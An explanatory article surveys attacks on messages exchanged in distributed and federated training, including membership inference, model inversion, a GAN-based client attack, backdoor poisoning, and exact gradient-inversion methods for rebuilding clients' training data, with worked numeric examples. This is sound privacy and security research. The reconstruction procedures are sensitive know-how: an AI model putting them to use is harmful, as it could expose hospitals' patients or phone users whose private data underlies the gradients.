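# Attacks on the knowledge shared in distributed deep learning, and the privacy-enhancing techniques that counter them

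## What the parties in distributed training send each other

In distributed deep learning, several computers train one neural network, and each holds part of the data or part of the model. This is useful because hospitals, banks and phone users have data that they cannot or do not want to hand over, and because large language models are too large for the hardware of most people who want to train them. In federated learning, the best-known form, the parties that jointly train the model on their private data are called clients. The clients keep their raw data and send messages to a server, which combines the messages and sends back the result.

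During training, the parties send each other information they compute from the model or the data. Anything sent this way is called a knowledge component. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Supeksala, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2025) identify more than twenty of them. In a briefing on federated learning, the European Union (2025) advises against assuming that such messages are anonymous.

Several such systems are in use or on trial. Google trains language models for its Android keyboard, Gboard, on what people type. Training is on by default and, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and idle. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model that drew on 17.8 million uploads. In medicine, four US cancer centres are testing a joint platform with eight pilot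 projects. In one of them, each centre trains a model on its own de-identified records to predict which patients need early radiation, and sends back the weights (Fred Hutch, 2026). According to its *Federated Learning* page, the US National Cancer Institute is funding four other centres in 2026 to combine adapters, small sets of extra weights, for the medical model MedGemma. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues, 2026) describes training across three German university hospitals, though on public tissue images rather than the hospitals' own patient data. Two further projects trained language models over the internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, produced a model with 8.6 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026)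 reports a run that produced a model with 72 billion weights and was open to anyone with the hardware. Both runs used public web text, so their participants had less reason to worry about leaked data than about sabotage.

### One training step

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Write $x$ for an input, such as a photograph, and $w$ for all the weights together. The forward pass computes a prediction layer by layer:

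$$\hat{y} = f(x; w) = f_p(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))$$

Each intermediate layer outputs an activation, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

The loss measures how far the prediction lies from the correct answer $y$. Training tries to make its average over all $n$ examples small:

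$$F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises when that weight rises. It has exactly as many entries as the model has weights:

$$g = \nabla F(w)$$

Software computes it by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the layers. The last operation moves every weight a little way against its gradient, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the step:

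$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and training repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The privacy problem is visible in the formulas because the gradient is an average with one term per example. When the batch contains a single example, the gradient depends on that example alone.

### Gradients and weight changes

In data-parallel training, every participant holds a complete copy of the model and trains on different data. The participants average their gradients and all take the same step. Data centres have long done this on machines with a single owner. McMahan, Moore and colleagues extended the idea to phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They coined the term federated learning and described the two schemes that most later work builds on.

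In the simpler scheme, FedSGD, the server sends the current weights $w_t$ to a selection of clients. Client $k$, with $n_k$ examples, computes the gradient $g_k$ on its own data and returns it. (McMahan and colleagues treat all of a client's data as one batch; later authors often have the client draw a smaller one.) The server then weights each gradient by the client's share of the $n$ examples:

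$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

FedAvg lets each client take several steps on its own before it reports. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 takes 240 steps and then sends a single message. That message holds either its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$ or the change $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$. For the server the two are equivalent, since it knows $w_t$ and can subtract. The averaging formula is

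$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

If each client makes one pass over its data in a single batch, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD. Doing more local work reduces communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised gradient descent. Averaging works better when all clients start a round from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models, the average had a lower loss than either model if both had started from the same random weights, but performed badly if they had started from different ones. In these schemes, the gradient or weight change that a client sends is called an update.

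In an example round, three clients train a model with a single weight $w$, which is also its prediction. The loss is half the squared error, so a client's gradient is $w$ minus the mean of its target values. The current weight is 4 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Client | Examples | Share | Mean target | Gradient (FedSGD) | Weight after two local steps | Change (FedAvg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
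| A | 10 | 0.1 | 8 | −4 | 7 | +3 |
| B | 30 | 0.3 | 0 | +4 | 1 | −3 |
| C | 60 | 0.6 | 6 | −2 | 5.5 | +1.5 |

Under FedSGD, the weighted gradient is 0.1 × (−4) + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.4, and the new weight is 4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.2. Under FedAvg, the weighted change is 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.3, and the new weight is 4.3. Both methods move the weight towards 4.4, which is the mean over all hundred examples and the best weight for this model.

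No client has sent a target value, but the server can work out that client A's mean is 8 by solving 4 − mean = −4. The calculation is only slightly longer with FedAvg. Two steps at this learning rate close three quarters of the gap to the mean, so a change of 3 implies a gap of 4.

Inputs are not this easy to recover from real networks, but McMahan and colleagues gave a case that comes close. If a text model's input is a list of the words that occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user has typed. They also noted that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and expected it to contain much less in general. The first claim is a theorem, but the second depends on the model and the batch, and most attacks on federated learning exploit cases where it fails.

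Current systems often compress these messages to save bandwidth, and any effect on privacy is incidental. In the run that Lidin and colleagues describe, each participant takes 30 local steps, then subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get what they call a pseudo-gradient. From each block of 4,096 entries, it keeps the 64 largest and rounds each to two bits. It stores what it left out and adds most of that to the next round's message. Each message is more than 146 times smaller than a full gradient.

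### Activations and their gradients

The schemes described so far require every participant to hold the whole model. If the model is too large for that, the parties can divide it by layers, and then they send each other activations.

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how split learning divides a model's layers between a client and a server. The client runs its data through the first few layers and sends the activations to the server, together with the labels. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and backpropagates through them. It returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which the client uses to update its own layers.

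Sending the labels weakens privacy, especially for language models. These models learn to predict the next token, so their labels are the input text shifted by one position, and a client that sends them reveals the text. A U-shaped split avoids this by keeping the last layers on the client as well as the first. The server sends its activations back to the client, which computes the loss itself. This doubles the communication. Some variants add further messages. In split federated learning, for example, the clients also periodically send the weights of their own layers to be averaged as in FedAvg.

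Pipeline-parallel training extends the same exchange to a chain of many machines, each of which holds one stage, that is, a group of consecutive layers. In the notation of Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, slightly simplified, stage $s$ with weights $\theta_s$ sends forward

$$h_s = f_s(h_{s-1}; \theta_s)$$

and, on the way back, sends to the stage before it

$$g_s = \nabla_{h_{s-1}} \mathcal{L}$$

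where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The word gradient thus has two meanings in this literature. The gradient with respect to the weights has the size of the model and, in FedSGD, goes to the server. The gradient with respect to an activation has the size of that activation and goes to the neighbouring stage. There is also a difference in how much mixing takes place before anything leaves the machine. An update blends all the examples of a batch, or of hundreds of batches, whereas activations normally leave with a separate set of numbers for each image or token.

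Avraham and colleagues put activations at hundreds of megabits for each small batch at each stage boundary, which is far too much for a home connection, so they compress them about a hundredfold. Their system has seven stages with many workers on each. Coordinating machines called trainers route every batch through one worker per stage, and workers on the same stage occasionally average a small part of their weights. This kind of run therefore involves both families of message. No participant ever holds all the weights, and the organisers also want to prevent any participant from obtaining the full set.

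### Predictions and whole models

Clients can also leave weights and activations at home and exchange only what their models predict. Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. In the distributed version, all clients run their own models on a common set of public inputs and send the logits to the server. For each public input $x$ the server averages the logits $z_k(x)$ of the $K$ clients,

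$$\bar{z}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k(x)$$

and returns the average, which the clients then use as a training target. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*, rank distributed systems by what they share, from data through models and extracted knowledge to results, and exchanges of logits belong near the last of these. The messages are small. Ten classes and 5,000 public images make 50,000 numbers, against about 1.66 million weights for one of the modest image models in the FedAvg experiments. The clients' models need not have the same architecture either. But the logits still come from a model that has trained on private data, and they carry traces of it.

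Some systems have no server. In the decentralised form that the European Union briefing describes, each device trains its own model and exchanges parameters directly with other devices. A common rule has peer $i$ replace its weights with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', $w_i \leftarrow \sum_j a_{ij} w_j$, where the factors $a_{ij}$ add up to one. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) describes a protocol that rotates the work by assigning peers the role of client or server. Removing the server removes one party that sees everything, but several others may take its place, since each neighbour now receives an individual peer's model. In Lidin and colleagues' run, every participant uploads its compressed update to a storage location that all the others can find, a validator scores the uploads and selects the best, and each participant downloads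 the selected updates and averages them itself. This openness does little harm when the training data is public web text, but a group of hospitals could hardly accept it.

### Who can read or alter the messages

The server in plain federated learning sees the most. It receives each client's update separately in every round, and it also decides which model the clients train. A client sees only the combined model at the start of each round, but it can subtract its own contribution. In the FedAvg example above, client C knows that the total change was 0.3 and that it contributed 0.9, so A and B together must have contributed −0.6. A peer in a serverless system acts as both server and client.

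The operator of a pipeline stage receives activations from the previous stage and activation gradients from the next. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that honest workers run the first and last stages, because these process the user data and compute the loss. They focus mainly on sabotage by the workers running the stages in between. A server that averages updates can compare them and discard outliers, but a corrupted activation goes straight into the next stage and may only be noticed several stages later, where an honest worker can be blamed for it.

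An eavesdropper takes no part in the training but taps the network between the parties. Ordinary transport encryption, the kind that protects web traffic, largely stops this attacker. The sender encrypts each message with a key agreed with the receiver, so anyone in between learns little more than the message's size and timing. Transport encryption doesn't hide the message from the receiver, however, and a server that has to average gradients needs to read them. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the server in Google's earlier Gboard system could directly access what the phones uploaded, which is why Google added further protection. The German hospitals communicated through a relay outside their firewalls, and in any set-up of this type, a relay that decrypts traffic before passing it on can read it too. Supeksala and colleagues assume in their review that the communication phase is open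 to attack. Where transport encryption is in place, that assumption applies mostly to attacks by participants rather than eavesdroppers.

An attacker in any of these positions may be passive or active. A passive attacker, often called "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. An active attacker departs from the protocol, for example by changing the model or its own messages. Conduct is a safer criterion than motive for telling them apart, because an active attacker may also target privacy. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), for example, lists a malicious server that undermines privacy by altering the clients' model parameters or the architecture. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) instead links the distinction to motive, with active attackers trying to corrupt the model and passive ones seeking other clients' data. The distinction matters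 in practice because passive analysis leaves no trace in the protocol, while another party could at least check an altered message. A defence that holds against a passive server may also fail against an active one.

Collusion means that several parties pool what they know. Suppose the server in the example sees only the total change of 0.3, but clients A and C tell it their own changes. The server subtracts their weighted contributions, 0.3 and 0.9, from the total, which leaves −0.9. It then divides by B's share of 0.3 and gets −3, which is B's update. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) notes that no scheme that correctly computes the sum can prevent this, and sets the case aside as hardly realistic when clients are many and far apart. That is reasonable for millions of phones, but in a consortium of three hospitals, only two need to collude with the server to reveal the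 third's update.

Security claims depend on assumptions about who colludes, and these differ widely. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) lets clients collude but at first excludes the server, on the grounds that large, regulated organisations tend to run servers while clients may be anonymous. An appendix then allows the server to collude too. Dolatabadi and colleagues require that fewer than half of the workers on any stage are malicious. Such limits are hard to enforce in a run that anyone can join, since one person may be able to enrol several machines under different names.

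Designers mainly use four privacy-enhancing techniques against attackers at the endpoints. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise so that one record or one client changes the distribution of outputs only slightly. All production language models that Gboard trains on user data use it, according to Google Research's *Synthetic and federated*. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute sums and products on data without decrypting them, but *Private and Secure Distributed Deep Learning* (Allaart, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) reports that it may require a very large amount of computation. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and can prove which code it runs. Google now relies on this technique enough that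 phones in the new Gboard system upload encrypted training data instead of gradients.

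## Kinds of attack and how they differ

Which of these techniques helps depends on the attacker's aim. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides attacks on joint training into those that aim to extract private information and those that aim to manipulate the model. Gradients can serve either aim. A server may recover a patient's scan from the gradient a hospital sends, and a dishonest hospital may send a false gradient to degrade the model for everyone else.

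### Extraction

Let $D_k$ be client $k$'s private data and $V$ everything the attacker sees, such as that client's updates over several rounds. In reconstruction, the attacker uses $V$ to produce an example $\hat{x}$ and succeeds if $\hat{x}$ is close to some example in $D_k$. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record $z$ and only has to decide whether $z \in D_k$.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, call reconstruction a search problem and membership inference a decision problem. A perfect reconstruction would show whether any given record was in the training data. Reconstructing data by testing candidates for membership is infeasible without a short list, because a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades can take about $10^{2466}$ forms. Wen and colleagues found no agreed definition of reconstruction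 or measure of its success, so it remains unsettled how close a reconstruction has to come to the original. They set recovery of the whole target data set as the goal, although a hospital would surely regard a single recovered scan as a breach.

Membership inference can do harm even though the attacker already has the record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) explains that if a model for dosing a medicine was trained only on people with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns the patient's diagnosis.

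In property inference, the attacker tries to learn whether $D_k$ has some trait unrelated to the training task. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of several parties training a model to tell men from women in photographs. One participant can infer from the model updates when a specific person first appears in the others' photos.

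The trait must be unrelated to the task because a useful model has to reveal something about people in general. If a medical model shows that a visible trait goes with a genetic disposition to a disease, anyone can draw conclusions about a stranger who has the trait, even if the stranger never contributed data. Shokri and colleagues argue that no one can prevent this without making the model useless. They therefore ask what a model reveals about its contributors beyond what it reveals about everyone else, which is a good test for several of the disputed cases below.

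Model extraction means building a copy of a model that its owner wants to keep private. In ordinary federated learning, clients have no need to do this because they all receive the weights. The attack matters where parties hold only some of the layers, as in the pipeline run that Avraham and colleagues describe, or where they share only predictions. Extraction can also leak training data. Kernel logistic regression, an older type of model that Shokri and colleagues mention, keeps some training records among its parameters, so extracting the parameters also reveals those records. Neural networks do not store records explicitly.

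### Manipulation

Guo and colleagues distinguish two aims here. In what they call a compromise attack, the attacker tries to degrade the model, usually by keeping the training from converging to a satisfactory result. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to work normally until a chosen trigger appears. If $t$ is the trigger, for instance a small sticker in the corner of an image, and $y^*$ the attacker's chosen answer, then the finished model should satisfy

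$$f(x; w) = y \quad\text{but}\quad f(x + t; w) = y^*$$

where $y$ is the correct answer for the clean input $x$. An accuracy test on clean inputs can expose a badly degraded model but will pass a well-made backdoor. Poisoning is the common term for the altered data or messages behind either attack, so it describes the means and leaves the aim open.

Guo and colleagues define attacks as intentional, so they exclude system failures and network congestion, even though these can also ruin a training run.

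### Who is in a position to attack

Attackers also need some kind of access, so the table lists the parties with the access to attempt each attack, whether or not it would succeed.

| Component | Extract examples, membership or properties | Extract the model | Degrade the model or plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client's gradient or weight change | Server; peers in a serverless system | No need, the receiver has the model | The client that sends it |
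| Combined model | Server; every client | No need, every client has the model | Server, directly; clients, through their updates |
| Activations and their gradients | The server, client or pipeline stage that receives them | The same parties, for layers they do not hold | The server, client or pipeline stage that sends them |
| Logits | Server; clients, from the average | The same parties, by training a copy | The client that sends them; server, by altering the average |

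Whoever manipulates is by definition an active attacker, whereas an extracting attacker can be passive or active.

### Rating the knowledge components

Supeksala and colleagues start from the components instead. Their review of 2025 sorts them into four groups:

- **Update information** includes gradients, weights and batch size.
- **Output information** includes logits and the outputs of intermediate layers.
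- **Parameter information** includes the points at which a model is divided between machines, and the factors used in combining results.
- **Reinforcement-learning information** includes rewards, policy gradients and the memory of past states.

*Private Knowledge Sharing in Distributed Learning* (Supeksala, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the review, defines knowledge broadly, to include any parameter associated with a model's output and anything that remains after training. The groups also overlap. Because a policy gradient is a gradient, it would fit in the first group as well as the last. The last group also contains the cell states of recurrent networks, although the review discusses them under supervised learning.

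The review then rates how exposed each component is to each attack in five families of distributed learning, on a five-point scale from "critically exposed" to "mostly resistant". It rates defences on a second scale, from "highly effective" to "minimal protection". The reviewers based these grades on their interpretation of literature from 2019 to 2025 and ran no attacks themselves. To rate exposure, they considered whether an attacker can exploit the component directly, how hard it is to obtain or reverse-engineer, and how often attacks have succeeded in earlier experiments. To rate defences, they considered whether the method obscures, limits or encrypts the component. They left decentralised language models unrated because they found too little evidence and no standard threat models.

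Gradients, for example, are rated as highly exposed to gradient leakage because earlier work had reconstructed training data from them, especially in the early phases of training. The rating is a fair summary of the literature, but it is the same for the gradient of a single photograph and the gradient of a large batch. A designer would need to know the batch size, the model and the attacker's position before relying on it.

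The list of attacks is harder to use because it mixes different kinds of entries. Membership inference is named for the attacker's aim, gradient leakage for a component, and eavesdropping for the attacker's position. The review also puts inference attacks and membership inference in separate, adjacent columns but cites the same paper by Shokri and colleagues for both.

The review also lists packet loss as an attack. A malicious relay could drop messages on purpose, but the two papers it cites for this are about decentralised training and training over unreliable networks. The countermeasures it lists include differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, neither of which recovers a lost message. It lists the same countermeasures against poisoned updates, although encryption that hides honest updates from the server also hides poisoned ones. One of its references for an attack called data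 skewing is a clinical study of early COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, presumably cited by mistake. The review is more reliable as a list of what parties send each other than as a guide to choosing a defence.

The ranking by Ma and colleagues, from shared data to shared results, is tidier because it separates what the parties share from what an attacker does with it. It is also coarser, because it counts ordinary federated learning as sharing models whether a client takes one local step or hundreds, although the number of steps greatly affects what the server can read. The two schemes also use the word knowledge differently, even though two authors worked on both. Ma and colleagues use it for something extracted from the data, such as a relationship between attributes, whereas Supeksala and colleagues apply it to every component.

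### Typical faces and actual photographs

"Model inversion" is probably the most confusing name in this literature. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) points out that the name covers two different attacks, both introduced by Fredrikson and co-authors. An attacker with access to the finished model can carry out either one without taking part in training.

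One of them fills in a missing attribute. The attacker knows most of a person's record and the outcome $y$, but lacks one sensitive entry, $x_1$. The attacker tries every possible value $v$ and keeps the one that fits best:

$$\hat{x}_1 = \arg\max_v \; p(v)\cdot \mathrm{err}\big(y,\, f(v, x_2, \ldots, x_d)\big)$$

Here $p(v)$ is how common the value $v$ is, and $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability of seeing outcome $y$ when the model predicts $f$. Whether the attack leaks information about the people in the training data depends on the model. In one early case, the model predicted doses of the drug warfarin, and the missing entry was a genetic marker. Shokri and colleagues report that the attack was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so it mostly exploited a medical fact that holds for everyone.

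Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, got a different result with decision trees, models that sort records through a series of simple questions. The published trees also disclosed how many training records had taken each path. With these counts, an attacker could identify 21% of the survey respondents who had admitted cheating on their partner, with no false positives. The attack was much less precise for people outside the training data, so by the test that Shokri and colleagues propose, this is a real leak about the contributors.

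The other attack produces a picture. The attacker has a face-recognition model and knows a name on its list. Starting from a blank image $x$, the attacker changes the pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence in that name:

$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda\, \nabla_x \big(1 - f_{\text{name}}(x)\big)$$

Model inversion keeps a trained model's weights fixed and adjusts the input, the reverse of training. Fredrikson and colleagues tested it on models trained on seven photographs of each of 40 people. They showed the reconstructed faces to online workers, who had to pick the matching person from five photographs or say that the person was not among them. For the simplest model, workers identified the person in up to 87% of cases. The photographs of the targets shown to workers were not in the training set, so the workers were recognising the person rather than matching a training image.

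Shokri and colleagues say the attack succeeded because each class contained only one person, so even an average of the class looks like that person. When they ran it on a model that recognises ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and birds, the resulting pictures were unrecognisable.

Gradient inversion also adjusts an image step by step, but the attacker tries to make the image's gradient match the one a client sent. Very different images can get the same confidence score, whereas a gradient depends on the particular examples in the batch. Classical model inversion therefore yields at best a typical member of a class, while gradient inversion can recover an actual image from the client's batch. The review by Supeksala and colleagues blurs this distinction, because it describes model inversion as producing representative inputs but cites a study of gradient leakage as one of its sources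 for the attack.

### Generated images of a class

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, brought class images into joint training, with an ordinary client as the attacker. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which a generator makes images and a discriminator judges them. In their example, the victim has handwritten 3s and 1s. The attacker has only 1s and wants to know what the victim's other class looks like. In each round, the attacker

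1. downloads the shared model and uses a copy of it as the discriminator;
2. trains a generator until the copy classifies its images as 3s;
3. gives these fakes a false label and adds them to the local training data;
4. trains on the mixture and uploads the result like any other client.

In the next training pass, the victim has to train the model to separate real 3s from fake ones that carry another label. This adds more detail about the real 3s to the shared model, which improves the generator. Because the attacker only needs the shared model, hiding individual updates from the server doesn't help. Hitaj and colleagues found that noise designed to protect single records did not stop the attack as long as the model kept learning.

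They conclude that collaborative deep learning is "fundamentally broken", but their experiments support a narrower claim, because they used handwritten digits and 400 photographs of 40 faces, and in both data sets the members of a class look much alike. Shokri and colleagues point out in another context that any convincing 1 resembles all the 1s in the training data, whether or not it was among them.

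Hitaj and colleagues concede that their results "may or may not be regarded as privacy violations", and their examples show why. If a class holds about 6,000 horse pictures under a meaningless label, the attacker learns that it contains animals and not cars. If the class holds voice recordings, the generator would produce babble, perhaps in a recognisable language. If it holds photographs of a woman called Alice, the generator produces a face that looks like Alice, even though no such photograph exists.

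What a generated image reveals depends on how many people the class contains. If there is only one, a convincing image exposes that person, even if the exact photograph stays hidden. If there are thousands, the image identifies none of them but shows what sort of data the client holds. This is property inference, and it can still do harm, for example if all the generated patients have cancer. The same reasoning explains why protecting single records did not help. Removing one photograph of Alice would barely change the generated face, although removing all of them would make it impossible to generate.

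### Manipulating in order to extract

The client in this attack feeds false labels into the training to extract private data. A server has more power and can do something similar by sending out altered weights that make the clients' next gradients easier to extract data from. Both attacks would count as poisoning if classified by method, but classifying them by aim, as extraction, is more useful for the victim, who loses private data and may notice nothing wrong with the model.

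The choice of defence still depends on how the attacker behaves. Discarding outlying updates offers no protection when the server is the attacker. Monitoring the model's accuracy isn't enough either, because a poisoning client may be trying to obtain other clients' records, and has good reason to leave the accuracy intact. Wen and colleagues cite experiments by Tramèr and others in which poisoned training data made a model memorise more, which made membership inference and data extraction more effective.

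## Rebuilding training data from gradients

In FedSGD, the server receives each client's gradient and has the weights the client used to compute it. For some networks, the server can then calculate the client's data exactly, by division and subtraction, while still following the protocol. For others, it has to search for an input that would give the same gradient, and this search fails with many current image models.

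### Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole input. Neuron $j$ has one weight per input value, collected in the vector $w_j$, and a single number $b_j$ called the bias. It computes the sum $s_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. The common activation function ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero, so the neuron is active only if $s_j$ is positive.

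Write $c_j$ for the rate at which the loss changes with $s_j$. A change in the bias moves the sum one for one, and a change in a weight moves it in proportion to the input value at that position. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\nabla_{w_j}\ell = c_j\,x \qquad\qquad \nabla_{b_j}\ell = c_j$$

Dividing the first by the second yields $x$. The server doesn't have to know $c_j$, because it cancels. With a batch, the contributions of all samples that activate the neuron add up. If $A_j$ is the set of these samples, the server sees

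$$G_j = \sum_{i \in A_j} c_{ij}\,x_i \qquad\qquad h_j = \sum_{i \in A_j} c_{ij}$$

The division still returns an exact sample if $A_j$ has only one member. Otherwise it returns a mixture.

Suppose a client holds two samples, $x_1 = (1, 3)$ with label 2 and $x_2 = (2, 1)$ with label 1, where labels are whole numbers from 0 to 3. The network has two neurons without biases. Neuron A adds the two input values, and neuron B subtracts the second from the first. The prediction is A's output plus twice B's output, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over both samples. The first sample activates only A, because 1 − 3 is negative, and the model predicts 4. The second sample activates both neurons, and the model predicts 5.

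| Neuron | Active for | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (5, 5) | 3 | (1.67, 1.67) |
| B | $x_2$ | (8, 4) | 4 | (2, 1) |

Neuron B isolates the second sample, so the ratio of its weight gradient to its bias gradient is $x_2$ = (2, 1). The server runs $x_2$ through its own copy of the model and gets the prediction 5. B's bias gradient is half the error times B's output weight of 2, so the error is 4 and the label is 1. At neuron A, whose output weight is 1, this sample must have contributed 2 to the bias gradient and 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2) to the weight gradient. Subtracting these contributions from A's gradients leaves a bias gradient of 1 and a weight gradient of (1, 3), whose ratio is $x_1$.

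The server can use the same calculation to reject false results. If the server mistook A's original ratio (1.67, 1.67) for a sample, the model would predict 3.33. A bias gradient of 3 would then require the label −2.67, which doesn't exist.

### Peeling a batch apart

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, apply this procedure, which they call peeling, to batches of up to 1,024 samples. In each pass, the server

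1. divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient for every neuron and merges results that coincide;
2. tests whether each result is a real sample and finds its label;
3. subtracts the gradient that the confirmed samples would have produced;
4. starts again with the remainder, and stops when no result passes the test.

The test matters because subtracting a false sample would corrupt every later step. In a classifier with softmax outputs and the usual cross-entropy loss, a sample with label $y$ in a batch of $B$ should contribute

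$$c_j(y) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_k \big(p_k - [k = y]\big)\,\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial s_j}$$

to the bias gradient of neuron $j$. Here $u_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $p_k$ is its probability, and the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The server can calculate everything on the right except $y$, so it tries each possible label. For a real sample, the correct label reproduces the observed bias gradient exactly. For a mixture, no label does. The server thus knows which of its results are real without ever seeing the client's data, and in the experiments the labels it assigned were always correct.

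The term peeling comes from erasure codes, which let a receiver restore a message when part of the transmission is lost. In a Luby transform code, the sender transmits many check bits, each combining a random selection of message bits. A check bit made from a single message bit equals that bit. The receiver removes the known bit from all other check bits, which leaves some of them with only one unknown bit, and repeats the process. In the attack, samples correspond to message bits and neurons to check bits. The codes need only slightly more check bits than message bits if the sizes of the selections follow a suitable distribution. This guarantee does not carry over to the attack, because the data and the weights determine which samples activate a neuron, so the selection is not random.

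Earlier attacks of this kind stopped after the first division, so they could not recover samples inside the batch's convex hull. A neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary in input space, and such a boundary can isolate a single sample only if that sample is a corner of the hull. Peeling removes the outer samples, so inner ones become corners.

The process needs at least one isolated sample to begin. If each neuron had a one-half probability of being active for each sample, independently, the chance that a given neuron isolates one of 100 samples would be about $10^{-28}$. Real activations are much less even, because some neurons have weights that point away from the average image, so only unusual images activate them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found that the first images recovered were visibly atypical, for example darker than the rest. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered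 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes and then stalled. This order is bad for a hospital, since unusual records are often the easiest to link to a person.

The table gives the average share of samples that a passive server recovered from a single gradient.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
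| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| HARUS (phone motion data, in tables) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi summarise the ImageNet result as recovery of 94–100% of the samples in batches of up to 128. The recovered samples are exact copies. The share recovered drops sharply for larger batches, and on handwritten digits the attack already fails at 128.

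SPEAR, an attack that Dimitrov and co-authors published in 2024, also lets a passive server recover whole batches exactly. The weight gradients of all neurons in a layer are mixtures of the same few inputs. According to *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), the rank of the gradient matrix (the number of independent directions in it) typically reveals the batch size if the client adds no noise. SPEAR recovers the inputs by combining this structure with the many zeros that ReLU leaves in the mixing coefficients. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put SPEAR's limit at about 25 images of ImageNet size, and that of its successor SPEAR++ at about 65 for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

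Peeling works only if the client sends the gradient of a single batch, as in FedSGD, and the server sees it separately from those of other clients. The first layer must also be fully connected and use ReLU. All the experiments used a network with only two layers and 1,000 neurons in the first. Although the paper's abstract refers to an honestly trained network, the passive tests used random initial weights, so they show what leaks at the start of training. The calculations used 64-bit arithmetic, but clients often train at lower precision, which would make rounding errors build up with each subtraction.

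### Searching for an input with the same gradient

Most image models don't begin with a fully connected layer, and there the usual attack is a search. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced it in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The server starts with random noise and a guessed label, computes the gradient they would give, and compares it with the client's gradient $g$. It then adjusts the guess to shrink the difference:

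$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x,\,y}\; \big\lVert \nabla_w \ell(x, y; w) - g \big\rVert^2$$

The server can usually find the label first, which makes the search easier. With a single sample, the last layer's bias gradient for class $k$ is $p_k - [k = y]$, which is negative only for the correct class.

Geiping and co-authors improved the method in 2020 in a paper called *Inverting Gradients*. They compared the direction of the two gradients and disregarded their length, and they added a penalty for noisy pictures:

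$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w \ell(x, y; w),\, g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w \ell(x, y; w)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is small for smooth images and large for noise. With this objective, Geiping and co-authors attacked larger images and deeper networks than Zhu and co-authors had. The basic approach has barely changed since, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025).

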